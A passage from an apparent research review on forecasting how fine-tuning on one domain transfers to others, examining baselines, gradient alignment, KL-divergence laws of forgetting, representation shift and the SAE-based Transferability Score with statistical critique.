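| Noise ceiling | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Share of explainable variance (best result) | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Combining the signals predicts no better than the best single one, the larger model's pass rate. The signal in the fourth row looks strong on DeepSeek but is close to useless on Qwen, so testing on only one model can mislead.

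An existing checkpoint, a model saved from someone else's run, predicted gains better. Duan held out each run in turn and predicted its gains from those of one checkpoint of a different lineage. The average correlation was 0.52 on DeepSeek and 0.34 on Qwen, against 0.33 and 0.17 for all the earlier signals combined. These are correlations with single runs, so they are not comparable with those in the table, and the larger model's pass rate scores lower here, at 0.38 and 0.22. With separate base samples, the checkpoint's correlations drop to 0.37 and 0.28, still ahead of the larger model's 0.28 and 0.21.

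The two base models improved on largely different problems. On 152 problems that both could solve, but no more than half the time, their average gains correlate at only 0.25. Noise doesn't explain such a low correlation, since the noise ceilings on those problems would allow up to 0.82. Part of the difference may come from the token limits, which Duan set at 31,744 for the DeepSeek models and 3,072 for the Qwen models. Labels describing the problems, such as topic, number of steps and need for a key insight, account for just 2% of the explainable variance in gains on DeepSeek.

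This is fairly encouraging for interpretability. The gains are repeatable and depend on the base model, and signals from the model's outputs miss most of what could be predicted, so an internal analysis ought to help. Duan's results can't show that it would, because none of the signals was an internal feature. They also concern single problems within mathematics, in models with 1.5 billion parameters. The base models succeeded in at most about 10% of attempts on the main set of problems, so no score could fall by more than about ten points, and the results have little bearing on losses in performance.

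### A ceiling for whole domains

To find the ceiling for transfer between domains, researchers would have to train several models from one base on the same source domain and test them all on many held-out domains. They would need separate base scores for each half of the runs, tests whose scores depend little on answer format, and at least one more base model.

Cheng and colleagues repeated an experiment by Huan and colleagues, and comparing the two sets of results gives a rough estimate of the ceilings. Across the eight held-out tests, the two groups' RL gains have a rank correlation of 0.71 and their SFT gains 0.40. If these correlations are the reliabilities of a single run, the ceilings are about 0.84 for RL and 0.64 for SFT. Differences in scoring may have lowered the agreement, and eight tests are far too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% interval around the RL correlation runs from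 almost zero to above 0.9.

Any forecast scored across a handful of subjects has the same problem. With the fourteen subjects in MMLU-Pro, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.86, even if the subjects are independent. To narrow that interval, researchers need more domains, or more pairs of source and held-out domains, because adding questions to each subject would not help much.

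Noise also varies between tests. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RL on a mixture of six domains, using three random seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.3 points on MBPP, a programming test, and 6.5 points on a set of logic puzzles. A forecast error of five points would therefore be poor on MBPP but respectable on the puzzles.

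### What an internal forecast must beat

The easiest baseline to obtain is the base model's score, which predicts the final score much better than it predicts the gain. Among the problems that the DeepSeek base model solved more than half the time, Duan found that its pass rate correlated at 0.90 with accuracy after training and at −0.79 with the gain, because problems it already solved had little room to improve. On the rarely solved problems, the signals available before training explained 0.54 and 0.58 of the explainable variance in final accuracy, about twice their share for gains. A forecast of final scores from the model's internals could therefore look strong while mostly reflecting how good the model already was. The score of a larger model in the same family is harder to beat, as it was for Duan, but using it requires access to that model and the compute to run it.

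Text similarity is an obvious baseline but usually a weak one. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) reports a statistically insignificant correlation of 0.112 between average gains and the similarity of training data to test tasks. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) finds that similarity between embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a dataset or a task) doesn't predict transfer.

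Ranking training sets by their text similarity to the target problems can give the wrong order. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on problems that shared either a topic or a solution method with the target problems. For example, when the target was probability problems solved by finding a quantity that stays constant, one training set had probability problems with a different method, and the other had combinatorics problems with the same method. The same-topic problems were more similar to the target as text, but sharing the method was better in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 points in one set of experiments and 14.3 in the other. For Qwen, training on the same topic with a different method lowered accuracy by 6.3 points in the first set.

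This gives interpretability a stronger baseline to beat than text similarity. Anyone who can read the worked solutions can label their method, and that label alone would have ranked the two training sets correctly every time. The experiments favour the label, because Goudarzi and colleagues kept only problems on which three AI judges agreed about the method. They also used only mathematics problems, and it is harder to say what would count as the same method in law and engineering.

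Gradients are a more principled rival, and they come from inside the model. A gradient gives the direction in which to change the parameters to lower the loss on some data. If *g*<sub>i</sub> and *g*<sub>j</sub> are the gradients for two domains, a small training step of size η on domain *i* changes the loss on domain *j* by about

$$-\eta\, \langle g_i, g_j \rangle$$

When two domains' gradients point in similar directions, their inner product is positive, and training on one domain should help the other. Yang and colleagues used the cosine between gradients, which ignores their lengths, to decide which of six domains to train on at each step. Compared with the best alternative schedule, their method raised average accuracy by 1.8 points on Qwen and 1.6 on Llama.

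A better schedule is only indirect evidence of a good forecast. Yang and colleagues also trained on each domain alone and found that the domains' ranking by gradient alignment broadly matched their ranking by gains in other domains. Table-reading was near the top of both rankings, and mathematics was near the bottom. Training on tables improved simulation, the task of predicting what a program does, by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics improved it by 5.0. However, mathematics and code scores improved even when the schedule gave those domains less training, which one would not expect from their poorly aligned gradients. The cosine is also symmetric, so, like Hu and colleagues' divergence, it misses one-way transfer. The approximation holds for only one small step, whereas a training run takes hundreds.

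Gradients did much worse in a study of forgetting. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned models on dozens of tasks and measured how much worse each became on texts from its earlier training. For a one-billion-parameter model, no measure of similarity between the new task and the old text had a correlation with forgetting above 0.1 in absolute value. The inner product of gradients reached 0.061. By contrast, *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier using features based largely on loss and gradients ranks a training text the model will memorise above one it won't about 96% of the time, and 92% when applied to a different model. Transfer and forgetting, which are effects on data other than the fine-tuning examples, seem much harder to predict from gradients than memorisation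 of the examples themselves.

Similarity between a model's own representations also predicts transfer inconsistently. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tests several such measures on transfer between African languages. When the task is finding names in text, one measure has a rank correlation with transfer of 0.60 for one model and 0.37 for another. A different measure has a correlation close to zero for both models.

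The strongest competing forecasts use the results of earlier training. In Duan's experiments, one checkpoint was enough. Jin and Ren predicted forgetting from a table of past fine-tuning runs, plus the new run's results on 30 texts. On familiar kinds of task, their best method scored 58.16 on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 55.46 for a method based on text embeddings and 6.4 for random guessing. On unfamiliar kinds of task, both methods scored about 43. Past runs may therefore help less when the new training is unlike earlier training, which is also when a forecast would be most useful.

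Prediction can become very accurate with enough past runs. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times with different data and settings. Its predictor uses 14 measurements of the dataset and 10 from the first 100 steps of training. On 370 new runs, the predictor's root mean squared error was 1.47 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 95.1% of its predictions were within three points. A predictor that used the scores of smaller models had an error of 2.11 points. Another, which used only how well the base model could predict the training text, had an error of 6.58 points. This last predictor's estimates still had a correlation of 0.92 with the true scores, though only a third of them were within three points.

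TuneAhead predicts final scores, but every run in the main experiment started from the same model, so predicting the score amounts to predicting the gain. Its target was still much easier than predicting why engineering scores fall and law scores don't after the same successful training. The published errors imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points, and fewer than half of the test runs scored above 50%. Much of the task was to spot runs that would badly damage the model, for example because the data was full of duplicates.

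The first 100 steps matter a great deal. Without them, the typical error was 3.50 points. Doubling them to 200 brought almost no further improvement. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, explain this by dividing the expected squared error after *c* steps into two parts:

$$L(c) = L_{\text{int}} + V_{\text{opt}}(c)$$

As the forecaster watches more of the training, the second part shrinks, with diminishing returns, but the first remains. A forecast made before training is subject to both parts in full. Comparing it with a method that has seen some training is a little unfair, but the comparison is practical for a developer, since Luo and Long's 100 steps took under eight minutes, against roughly three GPU-hours for a full run.

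An internal forecast should be tested against these rival methods on several models, because it may beat them on one model and not on another. For example, *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) predicted how many more mathematics problems a model would solve with more time to think. For Claude Opus 4.8, its detailed method had an error of 2.87 solved attempts out of 171, compared with 7.16 for a simple formula. For GPT-5.5, the simple formula had the lower error, 2.40 compared with 3.66.

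The relevant baselines also depend on when the forecast is made. Before anyone has trained a new base model, there is no checkpoint to copy from, and a forecast from the model's internals has to beat forecasts based on base scores, larger models, labels for the solution method and gradients. Once one trained version exists, its gains on the held-out domains become the baseline to beat.

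## Predicting transfer from how far the model moves in training

The simplest way to predict transfer from the internals of Qwen and Gemma would be to measure how far training on a given domain moved each model, which requires no understanding of what the models compute. A model that moved little would be expected to keep its old abilities and perhaps extend them. Fine-tuning often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at things it could already do, and large changes inside the model are a plausible cause.

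### Movement of the representations

Huan and colleagues use this idea to explain why RL transferred better than SFT in their experiments. They ran the same questions through a model before and after training and recorded its activations at every layer. To reduce thousands of numbers to two, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The shift is the distance between the old and new average positions along the first two directions:

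$$d = \left\| \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(z_\ell^{\text{after}} - z_\ell^{\text{before}}\right)\right\|$$

Here *z* is the average position of a domain's questions at layer ℓ, and *L* is the number of layers.

This measure can miss large changes. If the activations move ten units one way at one layer and ten units the opposite way at the next, the two movements cancel. The measure also excludes any movement outside the two chosen directions. Its units depend on the model, so a shift of 40 in one model family may not be comparable to a shift of 40 in another.

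The table gives the shifts for the three models that Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics, starting from Qwen3-14B-Base. The change in average score, in points, is in brackets.

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, solutions without thinking | 21.4 (+4.6) | 10.9 (+14.0) | 113.7 (−16.6) |
| SFT, solutions with thinking | 19.2 (+22.1) | 6.7 (+15.2) | 38.2 (−24.5) |
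| RL | 8.5 (+26.2) | 3.5 (+20.8) | 36.9 (+7.6) |

On both groups of reasoning tests, the models that moved less gained more. This pattern does not hold on the non-reasoning tests. The RL model and the SFT model trained with thinking moved almost equally far, but the RL model gained 7.6 points and the SFT model lost 24.5. The SFT model trained without thinking moved three times as far as the other SFT model but lost less. Alibaba's own post-trained version of Qwen3-14B moved furthest, by 129.8, yet Huan and colleagues treat it as the best model of its size.

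Ranking the domains by shift doesn't help predict transfer either. All three models moved most on the non-reasoning tests and least on the other reasoning tests. A forecast based on that order would be the same for all three, but non-reasoning scores rose in one model and fell in the other two.

### Movement of the output

Researchers can also measure how far a model's output has moved. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities before training, π₀, with those after it, π:

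$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical. If a base model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, and training changes this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. It would also be 0.51 if the 90% and 10% were swapped, so the divergence doesn't show whether the model moved towards the right answer.

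Huan and colleagues found much lower divergences for RL than for SFT. On MATH500, a mathematics test, the divergence was 0.084 for the RL model and 0.372 for the SFT model trained without thinking. On IFEval, the instruction-following test, it was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the SFT model. Both models diverged more on MATH500 than on IFEval. On MATH500, the RL model's score rose by 27.4 points and the SFT model's by 16.8. On IFEval, the RL model gained 0.8 points and the SFT model lost 27.8.

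They also looked up how the base model would have ranked each token a trained model wrote. The average change in rank was 0.98 for the RL model and 10.6 for the same SFT model. In one word problem, 15 tokens changed rank in the RL solution and 390 in an SFT solution, though comparing these counts is somewhat unfair because SFT models can write much longer answers. The kinds of words also differed. RL mostly changed words useful for the task, such as "define" and "add", while SFT inserted "Wait" and "Alternatively" even when the model was asked to write an email.

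A model can move little on average in training and still change how it solves problems. Cheng and colleagues, whose RL run closely followed Huan and colleagues' recipe, used a language model to sort solutions by method. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's attempts compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the RL model's 16 attempts used binary search. Across 240 questions, 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a method that didn't appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. The base model might have used some of those methods if given more attempts, but RL at least made them much more common.

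### Divergence as a law of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that the amount a model forgets depends on one number, its average divergence from the base model on the new task τ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

This would be convenient, because a developer could estimate the damage to held-out domains using only questions from the source domain.

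The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with many settings for both SFT and RL. They measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, including IFEval and MMLU. As accuracy on the new task rose, RL left scores on the unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them. A quadratic function of the divergence between the original and trained models explained 71% of the variance in forgetting.

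Shenfeld and colleagues studied the relationship more closely in a small image-recognition network. They trained it on pictures of digits and clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much worse it became at clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. Across about 500 runs per method, the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence, which is measured from the network's output and explained 96% of the variance. Changes inside the network explained much less, 52% to 55% for activations and 34% to 58% for weights.

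Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small network to test cause and effect. If the base network, shown a picture of a 4, gave a 40% probability to "4", 20% to "8" and 40% to odd digits, the closest perfect answer would be "4" two-thirds of the time and "8" one-third. They generated SFT labels this way, and the network trained on them forgot even less than it did with RL. This is good evidence that the choice of target answers matters more than the training algorithm, at least in a small network. The language-model result is weaker evidence for forecasting, because the 71% measures how well a curve fits completed runs rather than how well it predicts new ones.

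### Whether later work upheld the law

Later studies mostly confirm that RL forgets less than SFT, but they find a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on three tasks and found a correlation of 0.52, so divergence accounts for about 27% of the variance in forgetting. Much of that may reflect the difference between RL and SFT. For two small models, they report results for two kinds of SFT, one using the model's own correct answers and the other using a larger model's. The version with the higher divergence forgot more in only two of the six comparisons.

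Their divergence figures also vary too much between tasks for a developer to predict transfer from a single curve. A Llama model trained with RL on Countdown, an arithmetic game, had a divergence of 70.6 and improved slightly on other tests. A Qwen model trained with SFT on MMLU had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points.

The law held up even less well in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), which tests it on two datasets. Models that diverged further from their starting point tended to forget more on one dataset, but on the other the correlation between divergence and forgetting was often negative. Each correlation comes from only six runs. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores fell as divergence grew, but larger models lost less.

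In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report that an RL model kept more of its earlier abilities than an SFT model despite a larger divergence. This is an apparent counterexample to Shenfeld and colleagues' claim, but that claim concerns divergence on the new task, whereas Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the tests of earlier abilities. Their RL run also started from the SFT model, so the two methods had different starting points.

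If divergence causes forgetting, penalising it during training should reduce forgetting, but the results are mixed. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty from RL made little difference in most cases. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that a stronger penalty preserved most of a model's range of programming solutions, but only by sharply limiting what the model learned.

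### Direction and timing

Shenfeld and colleagues' divergence is a single number for each training run, so it can't explain why the LIMO training hurt Qwen far more in engineering than in law.

A forecaster could instead measure divergence separately on each held-out domain. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that this is the divergence that matters, and that the new task is a good substitute only when it resembles the old ones. They prove a limit on how much the average reward on an earlier task can change:

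$$|\Delta S| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

*B* is the range of possible rewards, *H* is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and *D̄* is the average divergence per token on the earlier task. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *B* is 1. With answers of up to 1,000 tokens and a divergence of 0.0002, accuracy can change by at most 32 percentage points. At a divergence of 0.002, the limit is 100 points, which allows any change in accuracy.

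If training has hardly changed a model's answers in a domain, the model can't have lost or gained much ability there. A small change is therefore a reason to expect the model to keep its existing abilities, but not to extend them.

All these measurements need the trained model, so they can support a forecast made before evaluation but not one made before training. However, a forecaster can calculate a minimum for the movement before training. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a model that answers a question correctly with probability *p* must move by at least −ln *p* to answer it correctly every time, if movement is measured by KL(π‖π₀), the divergence with the two models swapped. The minimum is 0.69 for a question the model gets right half the time and 2.3 for one it gets right a tenth of the time. But it depends only on the base model's pass rate in the source domain, which a forecaster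 can measure without examining the model's internals.

### What movement adds to knowing the training method

Across fourteen other models in Huan and colleagues' data, the shift on non-reasoning tests has a rank correlation of −0.69 with the transferability index for those tests, so models that moved less generally transferred better. The correlation is only −0.17 among the eight SFT models and −0.14 among the six RL models. Most of the apparent predictive power therefore comes from the difference between the two methods, although the groups are too small to rule out a relationship within either one, and the index has its own problems.

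The training method is itself a rough proxy for where the training solutions come from. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four ways of training on the chemistry questions. The model forgot less with the two that used its own current attempts, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers. Chen and colleagues substantially reduced forgetting in SFT by having the model write new training solutions at the start of each pass through the data. A developer knows where the solutions will come from before the run begins, so a measurement of how far the model moves has to predict transfer better than their source alone does.

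How far a model moves during RL is of limited use for predicting transfer. A common measure of this movement, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which inputs the model represents as similar before and after training, and equals 1 when that pattern is unchanged. *PRISM* (2026) reports CKA of about 1.0 at every layer after RL in both models it examines. But Cheng and colleagues found that the same RL training lowered Qwen's score on ToolUse and raised Gemma's. If CKA stays near 1 for both Qwen and Gemma, it can't be used to predict which one will improve.

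Movement seems more useful for comparing supervised runs on the same task. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 48 runs of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CKA had a correlation of 0.96 with how much of their original ability the runs retained, and the correlation was already above 0.9 after the first pass through the data. Among runs on satellite images with nearly equal accuracy on the new task, choosing by CKA gave a model that retained 50.1% of its original ability, compared with 41.2% for a random choice and 56.9% for choosing by how far the model's final image representations had drifted.

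## Predicting transfer from shared features before training

A forecast made before training can't be based on measurements of how much training changes the model. The forecaster has to guess which parts of the model will change, and then work out how much each held-out domain depends on those parts. Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) combined the two steps into one number, the SAE-based Transferability Score (STS). It is the most direct attempt so far to forecast from a model's internals how training on one subject will affect others.

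### How the score is calculated

The method came from comparing Qwen's features before and after training on LIMO. Most of the 28,672 features hardly changed, and the 100 that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. If a forecaster could identify those 100 before training, they would then only need to check which subjects use them.

Zhang and colleagues identify them with in-context learning. They run a LIMO problem *x* through the base model and record the strength *z*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) of every feature *j*. Then they place two other LIMO problems with full solutions, *C*, in front of the same problem and record the strengths again. Using about 20,000 tokens, they average the squared change in each feature and keep the 100 features with the largest averages:

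$$D = \text{top 100 features } j \text{ by } \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\big(z_j(C, x) - z_j(x)\big)^2\right]$$

The second step uses about 10,000 tokens from each held-out domain *T*. The simpler version of the score, STS-act, adds up how active the chosen features are on that domain's questions:

$$\text{STS}_{\text{act}}(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in T} \sum_{j \in D} z_j(x)$$

The other version, STS-ICL, measures how strongly the same features respond when five solved questions from the domain, *C*<sub>T</sub>, come before a new one:

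$$\text{STS}_{\text{ICL}}(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in T} \sum_{j \in D} \big(z_j(C_T, x) - z_j(x)\big)^2$$

Solved examples show the model how people work in that domain, so the features that activate on them are probably ones the model uses in that domain. In both versions, a higher score means a larger expected change in performance.

Suppose an SAE has only three features, for equations, checking and dates, and the forecaster keeps the two with the largest squared changes instead of the top 100. On a mathematics problem, the worked solutions raise the equations feature from 2 to 5 and the checking feature from 1 to 3, and lower the dates feature from 0.5 to 0.4. The squared changes are 9, 4 and 0.01, so the forecaster keeps equations and checking. The table gives the strengths of all three features on a question from each of two held-out domains.

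| Feature | Engineering, alone | Engineering, after solved examples | Law, alone | Law, after solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Checking | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Dates | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

STS-act is 4 + 2 = 6 for engineering and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for law. STS-ICL is 2² + 1² = 5 for engineering and 0² + 1² = 1 for law. The dates feature is the most active on the law question, but it doesn't count towards either score because the mathematics solutions barely changed it. Both versions predict that training on mathematics will affect engineering more than law.

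### Whether solved examples preview the training

The first step works only if in-context learning changes roughly the same features as training. For LIMO, 57 of the 100 features that the solved examples picked out were also among the 100 that training changed most. Two random sets of 100 would share fewer than one feature on average. The overlap was 62 features when Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on programming problems, and 57 when they trained it on dialogues about men's mental health. It was much lower when they used raw activations instead of SAE features, because training spreads its changes more evenly across the raw activations.

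A further experiment suggests that the chosen features matter for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues froze Qwen's parameters and trained only small added modules that read 3,000 chosen features at each of five layers. Mathematics accuracy rose from 74.7% to 76.9% with the chosen features but fell slightly, to 74.0%, with random ones. The 2.2-point gain was a third of the 6.6-point gain from ordinary training on LIMO.

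Because the formula squares each change, the overlap would count a feature as a match even if solved examples strengthen it and training weakens it. The fifty-seven matches therefore show that solved examples and training affect many of the same features, but not that they change them in the same direction.

Other studies find that in-context learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can produce considerably different activations. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) compared the activations of small Qwen and Llama models given examples in the prompt with those of the same models trained on the same examples. The two sets of activations were not very similar, especially in the middle layers, though they were more alike near the beginning and end of the network. Zhang and colleagues took most of their Qwen measurements at layer 25 of 28, which may have helped their score, although it also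 correlated with performance changes at layers 15 and 20.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on behaviour. They studied 24 traits, such as cooperation and power-seeking. For each trait, they measured how the other 23 changed after putting eight examples of it in the prompt, and separately after supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples. For Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which had only been pretrained, the changes from prompting had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the changes from fine-tuning. For the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, the correlation was only 0.16.

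That result raises some doubt about the score, since all three models that Zhang and colleagues trained on LIMO were instruction-trained. It doesn't contradict their 57 matches, because Hunter and colleagues studied character traits rather than reasoning skills, and measured answers rather than features. But it suggests that anyone using the score on a new model should first check the overlap, which requires training the model.

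The preview works worst for reinforcement learning (RL), where the score is useful only for forecasting results before evaluation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to RL not training on written solutions, which leaves no obvious choice of examples to put in the prompt. Hunter and colleagues found that RL and SFT on the same trait had rather different side effects, with a correlation of 0.42, so a preview designed for one method may not suit the other.

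This failure matters a good deal for the puzzle of why Qwen's and Gemma's results moved in opposite directions on eight tests, because those were RL runs, and no version of the score computed before training works for RL.

### How well the score matched the results

To test the score, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma2-9B-Instruct on LIMO for ten passes through its 817 problems. They measured each model's accuracy on the fourteen subjects of MMLU-Pro before and after training. Then they correlated the score for each subject with the size of the change in accuracy, ignoring whether it was a gain or a loss.

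| Score | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-act | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| STS-ICL | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

STS-ICL is more consistent across models, but STS-act gave the best single result and needs no solved examples from the held-out domain. For the Qwen models trained on programming and on health dialogues, STS-ICL had correlations of 0.77 and 0.71.

Zhang and colleagues compared the score with other ways of using Qwen's internals. A probe (a simple formula fitted to predict the changes from activations) reached a correlation of 0.03 using raw activations and 0.08 using SAE features. The similarity between the model's representations of the training problems and of each subject reached 0.11. The best alternative, at 0.61, was the similarity between the model's representations before and after training, which measures how much training changed them. STS-ICL reached 0.79 in this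 comparison without needing the trained model.

These comparisons are useful, but they leave out the strongest competing predictors: gradients, the base model's score on each subject, and the results of training another model. The probe's failure is no surprise, because it has thousands of inputs and would have had at most fourteen subjects to learn from.

The quality of the SAE seems to affect the forecast. On Gemma, an SAE with about 131,000 features gave better predictions than one with 16,000. Zhang and colleagues also varied the sparsity, measured by the average number of features active at once. The correlation fell from 0.78 with 13 active features to 0.65 with 109, though it rose slightly between 37 features (0.72) and 63 (0.75).

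They conclude that the score works better when each feature stands for a single concept, as features in sparser SAEs usually do. The trend fits that explanation, although it isn't perfectly smooth and one or two subjects could account for differences of this size. Choosing features that changed less in the first step also weakened the forecast, as expected if the method works for the reason they give.

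All the published tests of the score appear to come from the group that invented it. Others could repeat them using the group's public code, PKU-ML's *STS (SAE-based Transferability Score)*.

### What a correlation across so few subjects can show

Zhang and colleagues calculated the LIMO correlations over only some of the fourteen subjects. They write that they selected "four MMLU-Pro domains with the largest and smallest performance shifts", which most likely means eight subjects, the four with the largest shifts and the four with the smallest. They had to train and test the models to identify those subjects, so their test of the score depends on results from the trained models, even though the score itself doesn't use them.

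With eight subjects, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 0.96. The lowest correlation, 0.60, has an interval from −0.18 to 0.92, so it is compatible with no relationship. Zhang and colleagues report much smaller margins, between 0.01 and 0.03, but these come from running each experiment three times, so they show how repeatable the result is on the same subjects rather than how much it would change with different ones.

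Leaving out the middle subjects also tends to raise a correlation, because it spreads the results further apart. There is a standard correction for this. If *r* is the correlation in the selected subjects, and *u* is the standard deviation of the changes in all subjects divided by that in the selected ones, the correlation across all subjects should be about

$$r_{\text{all}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 u^2}}$$

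For Llama, the standard deviation is 3.25 points across all fourteen subjects and 4.14 across the eight extreme ones, so *u* is 0.785. Correcting for this lowers the correlation from 0.81 to about 0.74. Using only the extreme subjects inflated the correlation only modestly, if the relationship is as strong in the middle as at the extremes.

A more serious problem is that engineering had the largest loss in all three models, usually by a wide margin. Llama lost 11.97 points in engineering and 5.7 in physics, its next largest loss. Gemma lost 9.29 points in engineering and 3.66 in computer science. Pearson correlations give a lot of weight to extreme values, so a score that gets engineering right can have a high correlation even if it gets the other subjects wrong.

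The published changes can be used to test some very crude guesses on the same eight subjects. One guess gives a 1 to engineering and a 0 to everything else. Another gives a 1 to every subject that involves a lot of calculation (engineering, physics, chemistry, computer science, mathematics, business and economics) and a 0 to the rest.

| Predictor | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-act | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
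| STS-ICL | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Subject involves much calculation | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Subject is engineering | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The calculation label does about as well as STS-act on Qwen and Gemma and worse on Llama. The Llama result depends on how business, which hardly changed, is labeled. Labeling it as a subject without much calculation would raise the label's correlation to 0.83, but that is a guess made after seeing the results, so it isn't a fair forecast. Still, the comparison suggests a simple explanation for much of STS-act's success. Features that respond to worked mathematics are likely to be active on any question full of numbers, and subjects with many such questions were often the ones that suffered.

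Nobody could have known to single out engineering before seeing any results, but the results from one trained model would have been enough. Excluding the catch-all category "other", the sizes of the changes in any two of these models have a correlation between 0.71 and 0.77, close to what STS-ICL achieves. A developer who had already trained Llama on LIMO could have forecast the sizes for Qwen nearly as well as STS-ICL by copying Llama's results. Hunter and colleagues found something similar for traits, where the best predictor of SFT's side effects was the effect of the same training on other models, with a correlation of 0.71.

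Most of this agreement between models also comes from engineering. Without it, the correlation between Llama's and Qwen's changes drops to 0.47, between Qwen's and Gemma's to 0.25, and between Llama's and Gemma's to −0.17. The models' losses differed considerably in the remaining subjects, and an internal forecast could be useful for explaining those differences. In chemistry, for example, Qwen lost far more than Gemma. Zhang and colleagues report Pearson correlations and their squares, neither of which shows whether the score predicts such cases correctly. A rank correlation over all fourteen subjects, or a correlation without engineering, would be more informative.

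The results for programming and health training would help here too, if they included the changes in each subject. Hunter and colleagues found that models changed in some characteristic ways whatever trait they were trained on, which they call drift. Engineering might similarly lose points after almost any fine-tuning. A score could then predict the damage from mathematics training without identifying anything specific to mathematics. To rule this out, the score would have to predict how the damage from programming training differs from the damage from mathematics training in the same model.

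### Size without direction

Neither version of the score can distinguish a gain in one domain from a loss in another, because both are always zero or positive. STS-act adds up feature strengths, which are never negative in the SAEs that Zhang and colleagues used, and STS-ICL adds up squares. So a score of 6 might mean a large improvement or a large loss.

In this experiment, the direction of change hardly varied. Llama got worse in all fourteen subjects. Gemma improved only in mathematics, by 1.41 points. Qwen's clearest gain was 1.53 points in biology. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aim to predict how large the change will be. Guessing "worse" every time would have been right in nearly every case, so not predicting the direction mattered little here. It would matter much more in RL, where gains and losses are both common.

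Transfer is hard to predict even within mathematics. Training on LIMO raised Qwen's score on one mathematics test and lowered it on another. The features that training changed are presumably active on both tests, so adding up their strengths can't explain why one score rose and the other fell.

Recording whether each feature rises or falls wouldn't be enough to fix this, because strengthening a feature can help in one domain and hurt in another. *PULSE* (2026), which looks for SAE features that indicate whether a solved example will be useful to a model, reports that 44.1% of the features active in exactly two datasets had a positive effect in one and a negative effect in the other.

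Some internal forecasts can be negative as well as positive. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used persona vectors to forecast how training on one value would affect others. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it shows the opposite. Two such vectors can point in opposite directions, so their similarity can be negative. The best methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for the similarity of the values' written descriptions.

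The score also has no natural units, so to convert an STS-act of 6 into a predicted loss in points, a forecaster would have to fit a line to changes already measured. Zhang and colleagues report that such lines explain between 36% and 80% of the variance, but they measured this on the same subjects they used to fit the lines. Scores from different models aren't directly comparable either, since each model has its own SAE. A forecaster can use the score to rank subjects within Qwen or within Gemma, but not to predict which model will lose more in chemistry.

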